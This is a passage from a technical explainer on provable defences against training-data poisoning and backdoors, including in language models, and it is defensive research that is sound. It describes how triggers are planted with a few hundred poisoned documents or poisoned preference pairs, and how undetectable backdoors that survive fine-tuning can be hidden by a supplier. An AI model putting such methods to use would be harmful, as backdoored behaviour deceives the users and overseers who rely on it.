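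Wang and colleagues consider disjoint shards the stronger defence. On CIFAR-10, disjoint shards certified about 46% of images at 10 changes and 34% at 20, while methods based on random samples stayed below 40% and 25%. Disjoint shards also avoid the small chance of a false certificate that comes with random sampling. But Jia and colleagues count a rewritten example as one change, while Wang and colleagues count it as two. On MNIST, 100 rewritten examples are therefore equivalent to 200 changes for disjoint shards, and Wang and colleagues' figure at 200 changes is 86.5%, lower than bagging's 91.1%. Which method is better seems to depend on the task and on whether the attacker can rewrite existing data.

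All these figures are calculated as if the attacker could choose a new set of hostile examples for each test image, but a real attacker poisons the training set once. *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) uses integer programming to calculate how many predictions a single poisoned training set can change. It also replaces bagging's random draws with a fixed rule that limits how many models each example can affect. For a single inserted or deleted example, Wang and colleagues found that calculating the guarantee for all test images together raised it on CIFAR-10 only from 67.9% to 68.8%.

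### Enclosing a whole training run

*Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) certifies a single model without changing its training procedure. It keeps a lower and an upper limit for every parameter and updates both at each training step, so that the limits enclose every value the parameter could take under the permitted poisoning.

Suppose a model has one parameter, θ, and predicts θ for every input. Training starts with θ at 0 and uses ten examples, all labelled 1. Each step moves θ halfway towards the average label. The attacker may change one label to 0, which lowers the average to 0.9.

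After one step, θ is 0.5 with clean data and 0.45 with poisoned data, so the limits are 0.45 and 0.5. In the second step, the smallest possible move is (0.9 − 0.5)/2 = 0.2 and the largest is (1 − 0.45)/2 = 0.275. Adding the smallest move to the lower limit and the largest to the upper limit gives new limits of 0.65 and 0.775. Training can actually reach only 0.675 and 0.75, so the limits are valid but too wide. The lower limit is too low because it combines a starting point of 0.45 with a move that is possible only from 0.5.

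For a neural network, interval bound propagation calculates limits on each example's effect on each parameter. The method then adds the worst effects that the permitted number of poisoned examples could have. After training, it certifies a prediction if the prediction stays the same for every combination of parameter values within the final limits.

The method usually takes less than twice as long as normal training, but its error grows with every step. It also picks the worst poisoned examples separately for each parameter, although a real attacker must choose one set for all of them. Useful guarantees therefore tend to need large batches (the groups of examples processed at each step) or few passes through the data. The certificate applies only to one training run, with fixed starting values, settings and order of examples.

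Sosnin and colleagues compared Abstract Gradient Training with disjoint shards on MNIST, where the attacker could change only labels. Abstract Gradient Training took a few seconds, while training 3,000 shard models one after another took about 20 hours. The shards nevertheless gave stronger guarantees at every budget tested.

### Calculating the exact worst case

Mixed-integer programming can tighten the limits. It describes a problem with equations and inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers, such as a 0 or 1 for whether the attacker changes a given label. Sosnin and colleagues tried it on a model with ten parameters and 128 training examples, one of which could have a flipped label. Encoding the whole training run reduced the total width of the limits from 340 to 15 but raised running time from 2 seconds to 54 minutes. They also trained the model once for each possible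 flip and found that each new limit was reached by at least one flip.

Even exact limits for each parameter allow combinations of values that no training run produces. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) removes this last source of error by putting the changes to the data, every training step and the final test into one optimisation problem. The solver searches for more damaging attacks while lowering a proven upper bound on the damage any attack can do. When the damage from the worst attack found equals the bound, the solver has found the exact worst case. If time runs out first, the bound is still a valid certificate.

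The two papers applied their methods to these models and budgets, among others:

| Method | Model | Training data | Permitted poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract Gradient Training | One hidden layer of 50 neurons | Household electricity use, batches of 10,000 | Small changes to as many as 10,000 examples |
| Abstract Gradient Training | Last layer of a small image classifier | Retinal scans, batches of 6,000 | Up to 600 wrong labels per batch |
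| Abstract Gradient Training | Final layers of a network that predicts steering angles | Driving video | Label changes of up to 0.01 in 300 examples |
| Exact programming | Linear, 4 input features | 80 measured iris flowers | 8 examples replaced arbitrarily |
| Exact programming | Linear, 10 input features | 320 diabetes patients | Label changes of up to 0.5 in 50 examples |
| Exact programming | Linear, 9 input features | 100 artificial points | Up to 5 flipped labels |

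The budgets for Abstract Gradient Training are much larger than those for voting, but they cover far weaker changes. For the retinal scans, the attacker could change labels but not insert arbitrary images, and the earlier layers came from trusted training. About 600 wrong labels per batch were enough to reduce the guaranteed accuracy to the model's accuracy before it saw the new data.

Exact programming is still limited to tiny problems. There are about 75 million ways to flip five labels out of 100, and 1.2 billion ways to flip six. Within a one-hour limit, the solver proved its answer optimal only for five flips or fewer. The faster methods that bound training step by step certified nothing in any of the 2026 experiments, partly because the datasets were small.

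### Two hundred and fifty documents

In October 2025 Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor that made a language model produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. This held for every model size they tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the larger models trained on far more text.

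The experiment did not show that 250 documents would be enough for models larger than those tested, or for subtler behaviour such as writing code with hidden flaws. It also did not prove that 250 is the minimum, since a better attack might need fewer. The researchers placed the documents in the training data themselves, so the experiment did not measure how hard that would be for an outsider.

The absolute number of poisoned documents needed determines how much work the attacker has to do. If a backdoor needed a fixed share of the training data, say 0.1%, an attacker would need 1,000 documents in a collection of a million and a million in a collection of a billion, so collecting more data would itself be a defence. With a roughly constant number, collecting more data gives no such protection, and poisoning a negligible percentage of the documents can be enough.

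Voting certificates are also stated as counts. Certifying an answer against 250 inserted documents takes at least 501 shards, even if the vote is unanimous. Certification against 250 changes is achievable on MNIST, where Wang and colleagues used 1,200 disjoint shards to certify 86.5% of test images at 200 changes and 77.1% at 300. On CIFAR-10, 250 shards could not certify any image against 250 changes, and with 1,000 shards certified accuracy can't exceed the clean accuracy of 45%. These comparisons are rough, because the results are for images rather than documents and a backdoor attack also alters the input.

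A constant count does help the defender in one way. The number of shards needed for a given budget stays the same as the training set grows, so each shard model gets more data. If the bank had a million letters, each of 501 shards would hold about 2,000, which might well be enough to learn to sort letters. The bank would have to train 501 models and run all of them on each incoming letter. A simple vote would not work for drafting replies, because the models would rarely write the same reply. They would have to vote on each token (a word or part of a word) in turn.

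## What can be proved against backdoors and tampered models?

The certificates described so far let the attacker change either the input or the training data. A backdoor attack changes both. Suppose an attacker sends the bank a batch of letters that teach its model to book a refund whenever an odd phrase appears, and later sends a complaint containing that phrase. If the attack works, the model's answers to the complaint are:

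| | Complaint without the phrase | Complaint with the phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on clean letters | complaint | complaint |
| Trained on poisoned letters | complaint | refund |

A poisoning certificate for the ordinary complaint extends from the top left cell to the bottom left, and an input certificate for the clean model extends from the top left cell to the top right. Both certificates can be valid while the attack succeeds in the bottom right cell.

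The bank could instead calculate a poisoning certificate for the letter that contains the phrase. This would prove that poisoning did not change the answer to that letter, so the two cells on the right must agree. But it would not prove that the phrase makes no difference. The phrase may also change the answer of a model trained on clean letters, as any other adversarial example might.

The certificate must therefore cover both changes at once. Let J(S, x) be the answer to input x after training on S. The procedure J is (R, ρ)-robust at (S, x) if J(S′, x′) = J(S, x) for every training set S′ within R changes of S and every input x′ within distance ρ of x. Setting ρ to zero gives a poisoning certificate, and setting R to zero gives an input certificate. As with poisoning alone, the bank can calculate the certificate from the letters it has, even if they are poisoned and the new letter contains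 a trigger.

### Adding noise to the training set and the input

*RAB* (Weber, Xu and colleagues, 2020) extended randomised smoothing to backdoors by treating the training set and the test input as one long list of numbers. The method adds Gaussian noise to every training image, trains a model on the result, and uses it to classify a noisy copy of the test image. It repeats this many times and takes a vote. The theorem behind Gaussian smoothing then applies unchanged, and it guarantees the result of the vote as long as the total length of the attacker's changes is below the certified radius.

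If the attacker changes each of m training images by an ℓ2 distance of ε and the test image by ρ, the combined change has length √(mε² + ρ²). With σ = 1 and 10,000 models in full agreement, the certified radius is at most about 3.2, which covers nine poisoned images when ε and ρ are both 1. Covering 100 would require a radius of about 10, and the noise needed for that would make the images very hard to learn from.

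Weber and colleagues also tested RAB on triggered images that fool an ordinary model. It kept about 40% accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and over 30% on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Certified accuracy on the same images cannot be higher than these figures. RAB's accuracy was comparable to that of three methods that try to detect and remove poisoned examples but offer no proof.

*BagFlip* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2022) trains each model on a small random sample of the data, as bagging does, and randomly replaces some of the pixel values and labels. Most poisoned examples never reach a given model, and the random replacements may erase the changes in those that do. The threat set limits how many values the attacker changes in each example, but not the size of each change. This suits small, bright triggers, but the method gains nothing over plain bagging if the attacker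 can change every pixel slightly. The proof also treats a label as one more pixel, so the proof can cover altered labels only if labels and pixels have the same number of possible values.

### Combining training and input noise through privacy profiles

Each new combination of noise used to need its own proof. Saxena, Schuchardt and colleagues (2026) replace these separate derivations with a general calculation in *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy*. They treat training and prediction as two random steps and describe each by its privacy profile, a function δ(ε) that gives, for each ε, the smallest δ for which the step is (ε, δ)-differentially private. Here, two pairs, each consisting of a training set and an input, are neighbours if the attacker could turn one into the other.

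Let the winning label A have a probability of at least pA, and let its closest rival have a probability of at most pB. The definition of differential privacy implies that, after any permitted attack, the probability of A is at least e^(−ε)(pA − δ(ε)). The same reasoning applies to the event that the rival does not win, which has a probability of at least 1 − pB before the attack. The label A therefore stays ahead if

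max over ε of e^(−ε)(pA − δ(ε)) + max over ε of e^(−ε)(1 − pB − δ(ε)) > 1.

The guaranteed probability of A must exceed the largest probability that the attack could give the rival. The two bounds may use different values of ε, so the full profile gives a better certificate than a single pair of ε and δ. When the attacker can insert or delete R examples, Saxena and colleagues check the condition separately for each of the R + 1 possible splits between insertions and deletions, which gives a tighter result than using one profile for all of them.

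The method combines steps by tracking the privacy loss, which is the logarithm of the ratio of an outcome's probability with one neighbour to its probability with the other. Losses from independent steps add up, so standard privacy software can calculate the profile of the whole procedure from the profiles of its steps.

The calculation is simple for Deep Partition Aggregation, the vote over models trained on disjoint shards. Imagine picking one of N shard models at random and giving it a noisy copy of the input. If the attacker can change R shards, the combined profile is

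δ(ε) = R/N + (1 − R/N) · δ_input(ε),

where δ_input is the profile of the input noise. With probability R/N the procedure picks a shard that the attacker controls, and the proof allows for any answer. Otherwise only the change to the input matters.

With 100 shards and two labels, if the winning label has at least 95% of the votes over all shards and noisy copies, the certificate covers 44 inserted or deleted examples when there is no trigger. It covers 38 if the trigger moves the input by half the standard deviation of the noise, and 27 if it moves the input by a full standard deviation.

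Saxena and colleagues also apply the method to DP-SGD, a training procedure that limits each example's influence and adds noise at every step. Shard models need training only once, but DP-SGD is random, so estimating the vote requires many complete training runs. Each additional pass through the data weakens the certificate.

They tested both forms of training on MNIST and CIFAR-10, combining R insertions or deletions with a small ℓ2 change to the test image. The shard votes used 100 models for CIFAR-10 and 100 or 130 for MNIST. For poisoning alone, their analysis certified more than earlier analyses of DP-SGD. They also found an error in one of those analyses, a 2023 paper by Liu and colleagues. Its proof assumed that r altered examples could shift a training step no further than one, but the shift can be r times as large.

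All the models in these experiments started from a network already trained on ImageNet, whose weights the certificates do not cover.

### Adding limits on each poisoned example

*A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) describes the attacker with four limits: how many training examples it may change, how far it may move each example's features, whether it may change the labels, and how far it may move the test input. The attacker can replace examples but cannot insert or delete them. The defence trains each model on a random sample of k examples, with noise added to their features and optionally to their labels. It also adds noise to the test input.

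An f-divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions P and Q are. It averages f(P/Q) over outcomes drawn from Q, where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Rose and Oprea first calculate a limit τ_f on how far an attack can move the distribution of noisy training sets and inputs. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the limit is

τ_f = Σ P(s) · d_f(√(sε² + ρ²)/σ),

where P(s) is the probability that a sample contains s poisoned examples, and d_f is the divergence between two Gaussians that many standard deviations apart.

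The certificate then considers every way in which the votes could change within these limits. Let a, b and c be the vote shares after an attack for the winner, its rival and all other labels. The prediction is certified if a − b stays above zero for every a, b and c that add up to 1 and satisfy

D_f((a, b, c) ‖ (pA, pB, 1 − pA − pB)) ≤ τ_f

for every f in use. This is a convex optimisation problem, which standard methods solve quickly because it has only three unknowns.

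The strength of the certificate depends on the choice of f. Total variation, the simplest divergence, is the largest difference that the attack can make to the probability of any event. Under it, the winner can lose at most τ and the rival can gain at most τ, so a lead of more than 2τ is safe. For one of the settings below, with 2% of the training images poisoned and σ = 1, τ is about 0.59, so the winner would need a lead of about 118 percentage points. A lead cannot exceed 100 points, so total variation alone certifies nothing in this setting. Rose and Oprea use hockey-stick divergences, a family that gives the strongest certificate the vote shares allow if their limits are exact. These divergences contain the same information as the privacy profile, and Rose and Oprea also use them to rederive the formula for shard models.

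Their backdoor tests left the training labels unchanged and used these settings:

| Task | Training images | Models trained | Sample per model | ℓ2 limit for each training image and the test image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60,000 | 10,000 | 300 | 1 |
| MNIST, digits 1 and 7 only | 13,007 | 10,000 | 100 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.5 |
| CIFAR-10, airplanes and birds only | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 0.5 |

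On digits 1 and 7, the new method kept more than 45% certified accuracy when the attacker poisoned 2% of the training set, about 260 images. RAB certified almost nothing beyond 0.5%. The new method does better because it trains on samples. A sample of 100 images contains two poisoned ones on average, so the attacker's changes to that sample and the test image have a total length of about 1.7. RAB trains on all 260 poisoned images, which gives a length of about 16.

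This is a large improvement over RAB but not yet a useful defence, because a classifier that always answers "1" is immune to every attack and classifies about 52% of these test images correctly.

The certificates also depend heavily on how much the attacker may change each image. In Rose and Oprea's MNIST experiments on poisoning without a trigger, the certificates were much larger than those from plain bagging when the change was limited to 1, but barely larger when the limit was 2. A trigger that turns a square of nine black pixels white has a length of 3, which puts it outside the threat set of every experiment in the table.

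Label noise helped only in the two-class tasks. It allowed certificates for digits 1 and 7 to reach 3.5% of the training set when the attacker could also change labels, but with ten classes it damaged learning too much.

### When the attacker trains the model

All these certificates assume that the defender runs the training procedure. The bank bought its original model, so the supplier could have planted a backdoor without poisoning any data. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a buyer may have no practical way to find such a backdoor.

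Their first construction works for any classifier and uses a digital signature scheme, which lets the holder of a secret key produce signatures that anyone can check but nobody else can forge. The supplier adds a component that changes the answer whenever some of the input's less noticeable details encode a valid signature for the rest. The supplier can activate the backdoor by making small changes to any input. A buyer who can only query the model has no feasible way to find even one input on which the backdoored model differs from the honest one, because that would require forging a signature.

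Someone who inspects the weights might still notice the component that checks signatures. The second construction prevents this for certain simple models, including random Fourier features, in which the earlier weights are random and training adjusts only the last step. The supplier follows the training algorithm on clean data but draws the random weights from a specially structured distribution. Distinguishing the resulting model from an honestly trained one would require solving the continuous learning with errors problem, which cryptographers believe is infeasible. A similar result covers networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU neurons and assumes that another problem, sparse principal component analysis, is hard.

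These results limit what a verifier can achieve. Suppose an honest model is robust, while its backdoored twin has an adversarial example close to every input. A fast, sound verifier that certified the honest model would have to return "not verified" for the twin, so anyone could use it to tell the two apart. If the cryptographic assumption holds, no such verifier exists, so every fast, sound verifier must fail to certify the honest model even though it is robust.

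Randomised smoothing avoids this obstacle because it certifies the outcome of a vote over the base classifier's predictions on noisy copies of the input. The proof by Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter holds for any base classifier, including one built by an attacker. A trigger whose L2 norm is smaller than the certified radius therefore can't change the winning label.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

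A defender can sometimes neutralise a backdoor that nobody can detect. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) do this by exploiting a known structure in the correct answers, so the defender doesn't need to know anything about how the attacker built the model.

In the simplest case, the correct answer f(x) is a linear function with no constant term, so f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r) for any r. The defender picks r at random from a range wide enough to hide x, queries the suspect model at x + r and at r, and subtracts the second answer from the first. Each query looks random on its own, so a trigger in x is very unlikely to survive. If the model is right on 99% of random inputs, the result is right at least about 98% of the time, and the median of several repetitions is more reliable.

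Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove results of this kind when the correct answers are close to a linear or polynomial function of real numbers. In these cases, their defence corrects one answer at a time. For functions they call Fourier-heavy, the defender can build a complete replacement model without the backdoor. These functions depend mainly on a limited number of strong patterns, which the defender can recover by querying the suspect model.

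Neither defence requires access to the weights. However, there is no known reason to think that sorting customer letters follows a low-degree polynomial or has a suitable Fourier structure. Adding a random letter to a complaint does not produce a new letter whose correct label can be used to work out the complaint's label. The proofs show that a backdoor can sometimes be removed without being detected, but they do not give the bank a way to clean its language model.

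### Changes to finished weights

An attacker may also alter the weights after training. For small changes, the methods used for altered inputs also work. In the linear example from earlier, the input was (3, 2) and the total was 12. If the constant stays fixed, changing the weights by a vector of length r changes the total by at most r times the input's length, about 3.6. So no weight change shorter than about 3.33 can alter the answer. For neural networks, bound propagation can use ranges for the weights as well as the inputs, as Abstract Gradient Training does in its final check.

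A defender can also use smoothing by adding noise to the weights and taking a vote. With σ = 0.01 and a winning probability of 0.99, the certified ℓ2 radius is 0.023. A change of that size, spread evenly over a billion weights, would move each by less than a millionth. Such certificates are useful against rounding or minor hardware faults, but an attacker who can edit the file has no reason to make only small changes.

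If the supplier digitally signs the model file and the bank checks the signature before loading it, the check will detect any change made after signing by someone who lacks the signing key. The signature proves only that this is the file the supplier signed, so a backdoor planted before signing would go undetected.

A proof of training goes further by showing cryptographically that the weights came from running a stated program on a stated dataset. The supplier may be able to provide it without revealing the data. It does not show that the data were clean, and it must also cover the random numbers used in training, since the backdoor in random Fourier features comes entirely from tampering with these. A proof of training could usefully be combined with a poisoning certificate. The proof would show that the supplier ran the certified procedure, and the certificate would bound the effect that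 a small number of hostile examples could have had on the result.

Further fine-tuning is harder to guard against. No useful certificate can hold against unlimited fine-tuning by someone who has the weights, because enough training steps could in principle turn the model into almost any other model of the same design. A certificate must therefore assume a limit on the number of steps, their size or the data. If each of T steps moves the weights by at most c, the total change is at most Tc, so a weight certificate with a radius larger than Tc would cover it. The bank could enforce such a limit on its own training, but not on an outsider who had copied the model.

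The bank also cannot assume that its own fine-tuning will remove a supplier's backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues show how to build networks whose backdoors survive later training by gradient descent, the standard way of adjusting weights.

### Using several models when some may be unsafe

The bank could also buy models from several suppliers and rely on some of them being safe. A simple vote does not work for generated replies, so Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025) propose a different rule in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*. It uses k models and assumes that at least s of them are safe, without knowing which:

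1. Pick one of the k models at random and let it write a reply.
2. Calculate the probability that each of the k models would have written exactly this reply.
3. Accept the reply with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest values divided by the average of all k values.
4. If it is rejected, try again, up to a fixed number of rounds. After that, abstain.

In any round, the chance of producing and accepting a given reply equals the average of the s lowest probabilities that the models assign to it. This is at most the average probability under the s safest models. Summing over all harmful replies shows that the risk in each round is at most the average risk of those s models, and the risk over T rounds is at most T times that average. The rule works without identifying harmful replies, so the bound also applies to harm that no inspection would reveal.

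Suppose the bank uses five models and sets s = 3. Two models are compromised and always write harmful replies, while each of the other three does so once in 10,000 replies. With ten rounds, the risk of a harmful reply is at most 0.1%. If each round has a 30% chance of accepting a reply, the rule abstains about 3% of the time.

The rule can reach that acceptance rate only if the safe models agree considerably. If they favour different wordings, they may give each other's long replies very low probabilities, and the rule will abstain almost every time. The bound applies to a single prompt, so risk can build up as the bank sends more letters through the system. It also gives no protection if too few models are safe, which could happen if several suppliers built their products from the same compromised model.

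## Can generated text be certified against poisoned training data?

The bank's shard models would have to draft a reply by voting on one token at a time, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ different 20-token replies. This makes each choice manageable, but every token depends on the ones before it. If a few poisoned letters change the first word of a reply from "Your" to "We", the models write the rest after a different opening, and certificates for the original continuation no longer apply.

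### Stability and validity

A change from "Your" to "We" is also harmless, and a bank would care much more about a reply that moves money. Targeted Partition Aggregation, a method published in February 2026, therefore distinguishes two properties. Both concern every training set within k changes of the one in use:

- Stability means that none of these training sets would change any token of the output.
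- Validity means that none of them would produce a particular harmful output.

Suppose the bank's system reads a letter and chooses a tool, and each tool's name is one token. Of 100 shard models, 60 vote for "look up", 30 for "draft" and 5 for "transfer", with the other 5 votes scattered. "Look up" leads by 30 votes, so stability holds for up to 14 changed shards. A 15th could tie "draft" with "look up", but that would not move any money. The most efficient way to make "transfer" win is to convert models that vote for "look up", because each conversion narrows the gap between those two tools by two votes. After 27 conversions "look up" still leads "transfer" by 33 votes to 32, and the 28th puts "transfer" ahead.

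Validity helps the bank judge how much future poisoning its system could withstand. If the data may already be poisoned, the bank needs stability, because it can see whether the system chose "transfer" but not whether a clean system would have done the same. The bank could require "transfer" to lead by at least 2k + 1 votes before carrying one out. The clean system would then also have chosen "transfer", provided the attacker changed no more than k shards.

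### Counting the votes an attacker needs

The calculation is harder when two safe tokens are popular. With 45 votes for "look up", 40 for "draft" and 5 for "transfer", stability holds for only two changes. Converting 20 "look up" models would not make "transfer" win, because "draft" would still have 40 votes. Targeted Partition Aggregation finds the cheapest attack by levelling the leaders:

1. Move 5 votes from "look up" to "transfer". The totals are now 40, 40 and 10.
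2. Take votes from both leaders in turn. After 21 more moves, "transfer" has 31 votes and the leaders have 30 and 29.

The attack takes 26 changes in all, against three to threaten stability. The published formula for this number is

r = Φ[s−1] + ⌊(V[s] − Φ[s−1] + 1) · s/(s + 1)⌋,

where V[s] is the original vote count of the s-th most popular rival, s is the number of rivals the attacker must level, and Φ[s−1] is the harmful token's total before the last round of levelling. For the votes of 60, 30 and 5, s is 1 and the formula gives 5 + ⌊56/2⌋ = 33, although 28 changes are enough.

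The discrepancy arises because the proof in the paper's appendix defines Φ as the harmful token's vote count, including its initial votes, so the formula gives that token's final total. Subtracting the original 5 votes gives the correct 28. The theorem also states that an attack with r changes must fail, but 28 changes succeed, so the certificate covers only 27. These errors may be only in the printed formula, since the largest value reported in the experiments, 249 for 500 shards, is correct for a unanimous vote.

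### From one token to a whole reply

For a longer passage, the models vote on the first token, add the winner to the text, vote on the second, and so on. The passage's certificate is the smallest of its tokens' certificates. If three tokens withstand 14, 9 and 11 changes to the training data, the passage withstands 9. Nine changes cannot alter the first token, so the unaffected models all vote on the second token after the same opening. The second token therefore stays the same too, and so does the third.

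To certify validity, the method gives the models the first few tokens of a known harmful phrase and calculates how many changes to the training data would make them produce the next token. This covers the phrase only when it follows an opening that the bank has checked. An attacker might change an earlier, harmless token and induce the phrase after that. This gap matters more for letters to customers than for tool calls, which have a fixed format.

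*COPA* (2022) certified sequences of decisions in offline reinforcement learning, where a system learns to act from recorded experience. It calculates which actions poisoning could force in each state and searches for a lower bound on the total reward. The same approach could in principle be applied to generated text by following each opening that poisoning could produce, but the number of possibilities would grow quickly with the length of the text.

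Voting on phrases reduces the delay. Each model writes, say, five tokens on its own, and the vote treats the whole phrase as one label, so the models wait for each other only once every five tokens. But small differences in wording split the vote. In tests with five-token phrases, certificates for the first ten tokens were about as strong as with token voting, and later phrases were more robust. The researchers attribute the extra robustness to models falling back on standard refusals and other stock wording, so it is weak evidence that useful replies are more robust.

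### Several replies at once

The integer program by Chen and colleagues, mentioned earlier, finds the largest number of predictions that a single poisoned training set can change. The certified number is the size of the test set minus this maximum.

Targeted Partition Aggregation adapts the program to text. The program distributes K changes across the shards so that the harmful output wins on as many prompts as possible. The motivating example is a conversation in which a user receives dangerous advice and asks whether the model is sure, so the attacker must control both replies. This approach is less reassuring for the bank, because a single fraudulent transfer can do damage.

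The published program also contains errors. Its theorem treats the maximum number of broken prompts as the number that remain safe. One condition lets the attacker exploit only shards that already vote for the harmful output, which is the opposite of the condition in the proof.

These errors matter because the reported gains are large. With 20 shards and nine changes, considering 100 prompts together raised first-token validity for Gemma2-2B from 26.2% to 95.5%. A similar step did not improve stability at nine changes. An attacker with nine of the 20 shards can give the harmful token at least nine votes, so a safe token survives only if at least nine of the other eleven models choose it. Across the possible vote splits, nine shards picked at random would break at least 14% of the prompts that nine well-chosen shards can break. Individual certificates failed on about 74% of prompts, so some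 single choice of nine shards must break about 11% of all prompts. The certified share therefore could not exceed about 89%, and the reported 95.5% appears too high.

### Certified tool calls

The largest experiment used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers. The researchers split 50,000 examples covering 150 tools into 500 shards of 100. They fine-tuned OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, a language model with about one billion parameters, on each shard using low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added weights. They counted every other valid tool call as harmful.

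The median certificate covered 249 changes, or 0.5% of the training set, which is the most that 500 shards can certify. That is just under the roughly 250 documents that planted a backdoor in the experiment described earlier. If a rewrite counts as two changes, as before, the certificate covers only 124 rewrites.

A median this high means at least half of the votes were unanimous or nearly so. The vote chose the correct tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning, so a certified call can still be wrong. The certificate covers only the data added in post-training, the tuning that follows a model's initial training on a large body of text.

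Running the 500 models one after another on a single graphics processor took 150 seconds per call, compared with 0.3 seconds for the original model. Running them in parallel could remove most of this delay, but the bank would still need 500 runs per call. Training only the last three layers let the models share more computation and made the system up to 5.9 times faster, but it lowered accuracy to 54% and the median certificate to 163 changes.

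### Certificates for preference training

Developers often follow supervised fine-tuning with preference training, which uses pairs of replies where one is marked as better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they train a reward model on these judgements and then train the language model to score well on it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model to raise the probability of preferred replies relative to rejected ones.

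The researchers split Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless preference dataset into 20 shards and used DPO to train three models on each. They compared the ordinary vote with the run-off described earlier, in which every model chooses between the two leading tokens. In the table, certified length is the average number of tokens at the start of a reply that no attack of the stated size can change.

| Model | Vote | First token certified, 1 change | First token certified, 9 changes | Certified length, 1 change | Certified length, 5 changes | Certified length, 9 changes |
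|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Ordinary | 94.6% | 45.5% | 6.1 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| OLMo-1B | Run-off | 100% | 62.0% | 8.1 | 3.7 | 0.8 |
| Gemma2-2B | Ordinary | 86.3% | 9.6% | 5.8 | 1.3 | 0.3 |
| Gemma2-2B | Run-off | 100% | 42.4% | 8.3 | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | Ordinary | 91.8% | 22.5% | 6.3 | 2.1 | 0.5 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | Run-off | 100% | 53.9% | 8.0 | 4.5 | 1.3 |

The eight-token result therefore holds against a single inserted or deleted preference pair. With nine changes, the average is about one token. The models chose tokens partly at random, so the certificates require fixed random seeds here too.

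Validity held up better as the number of changes grew. For the three models, individual certificates ruled out an average of 20 to 25 tokens of a given unsafe reply after one change, and 8 to 9 tokens after nine. But the test used only one exact unsafe reply from the dataset for each prompt. A certificate against one wording does not cover a paraphrase, and nobody can list every sentence that might mislead a customer. Tool calls suit the method better because the bank knows which tools move money.

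The tool-call certificates are much larger than the preference-training ones, but the experiments differed too much to show that supervised fine-tuning is safer. The tool-call experiment used 500 shards and a single choice among 150 tools, while the preference-training experiment used 20 shards and free text.

Preference-training methods also seem to differ in how easily poisoning affects them. In *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) planted a backdoor through DPO by poisoning 0.5% of the data. They report that RLHF with proximal policy optimisation, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, required poisoning 4% or more. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (2025) compares the two approaches theoretically, for an attacker who supplies new preference data to impose a chosen behaviour. Neither comparison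 gives a certificate for a trained language model.

### Attacks before and after voting

Voting also blocked a real attack much larger than any the certificates cover. The attack came from *PoisonBench* (2024), a benchmark for poisoned preference data. It altered about 10% of the preferred replies so that adding a fixed question to a prompt would make the model mention a chosen subject, such as Tesla. The researchers measured its success by the increase in such mentions over a clean model.

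For OLMo-1B with Tesla as the subject, the attack's success rate fell from 48.9% with one model to 5.7% with a vote among 20 models. The vote reduced the success rate in all 24 combinations of model, subject and sampling temperature, to at most 5.7%. Poisoning 10% of the data would normally put poisoned examples in every shard, so no certificate for 20 shards explains this result.

Part of the reduction may come from shorter training. The single model trained for 5,000 steps, while each shard model trained for 250. A model that learns less from the preference data may also learn less of the backdoor, and the published comparison does not include a single model trained for 250 steps. The attack was also not designed to defeat voting, so one that was might succeed more often.

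### Bounding the effect of flipped preferences

*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) avoids training many models, but its proof covers only language models that score each reply by a weighted sum of fixed features. In these models, swapping the preferred and rejected replies in a pair shifts that pair's gradient, the direction in which it pushes the weights, by βv. The vector v is the difference between the two replies' features, and β controls how strongly training keeps the model near its starting point. The shift does not depend on the weights, so the bank can calculate its length for every pair before training, without knowing which labels are false.

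Their method, Trim-K, removes the K pairs with the longest possible shifts. If N is the total number of pairs, δ is the longest shift left after trimming and S is the sum of the K longest, the average gradient differs from that of clean, untrimmed training by at most

(Kδ + S)/N + Kδ/(N − K).

The first term covers the information lost by trimming, and the second covers up to K flips among the remaining pairs. Without a defence, K flips can shift the average gradient by at most S/N, which is smaller than the first term alone, so this formula never gives a better gradient guarantee than ordinary DPO. A tighter version could give a better guarantee if the removed pairs resemble the rest, but calculating it requires the clean labels. In experiments, Yang and colleagues found that trimming helped most when the flips were concentrated on the pairs it removes.

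The guarantee for the final weights can be very weak. Suppose there are 10,000 pairs and 100 flips, β is 0.1, and every v has length 1. The gradient bound is about 0.003. To bound the change in the weights, the proof divides this by a measure of the training objective's curvature, which with 100 features is at most 0.000025. The bound on the change is then at least 120, and a change that large could reverse almost any preference between two replies. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the curvature can be small. They add a penalty that increases it, but the penalty also makes the result differ more from that of ordinary training on clean data.

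### Attackers who respond to feedback

If the bank keeps retraining on customers' ratings, an attacker can watch how the system changes and adjust the next hostile rating. The shard certificate also assumes that all other training examples stay the same, which may not hold here, because one hostile rating may change later replies and therefore the ratings that honest customers give them.

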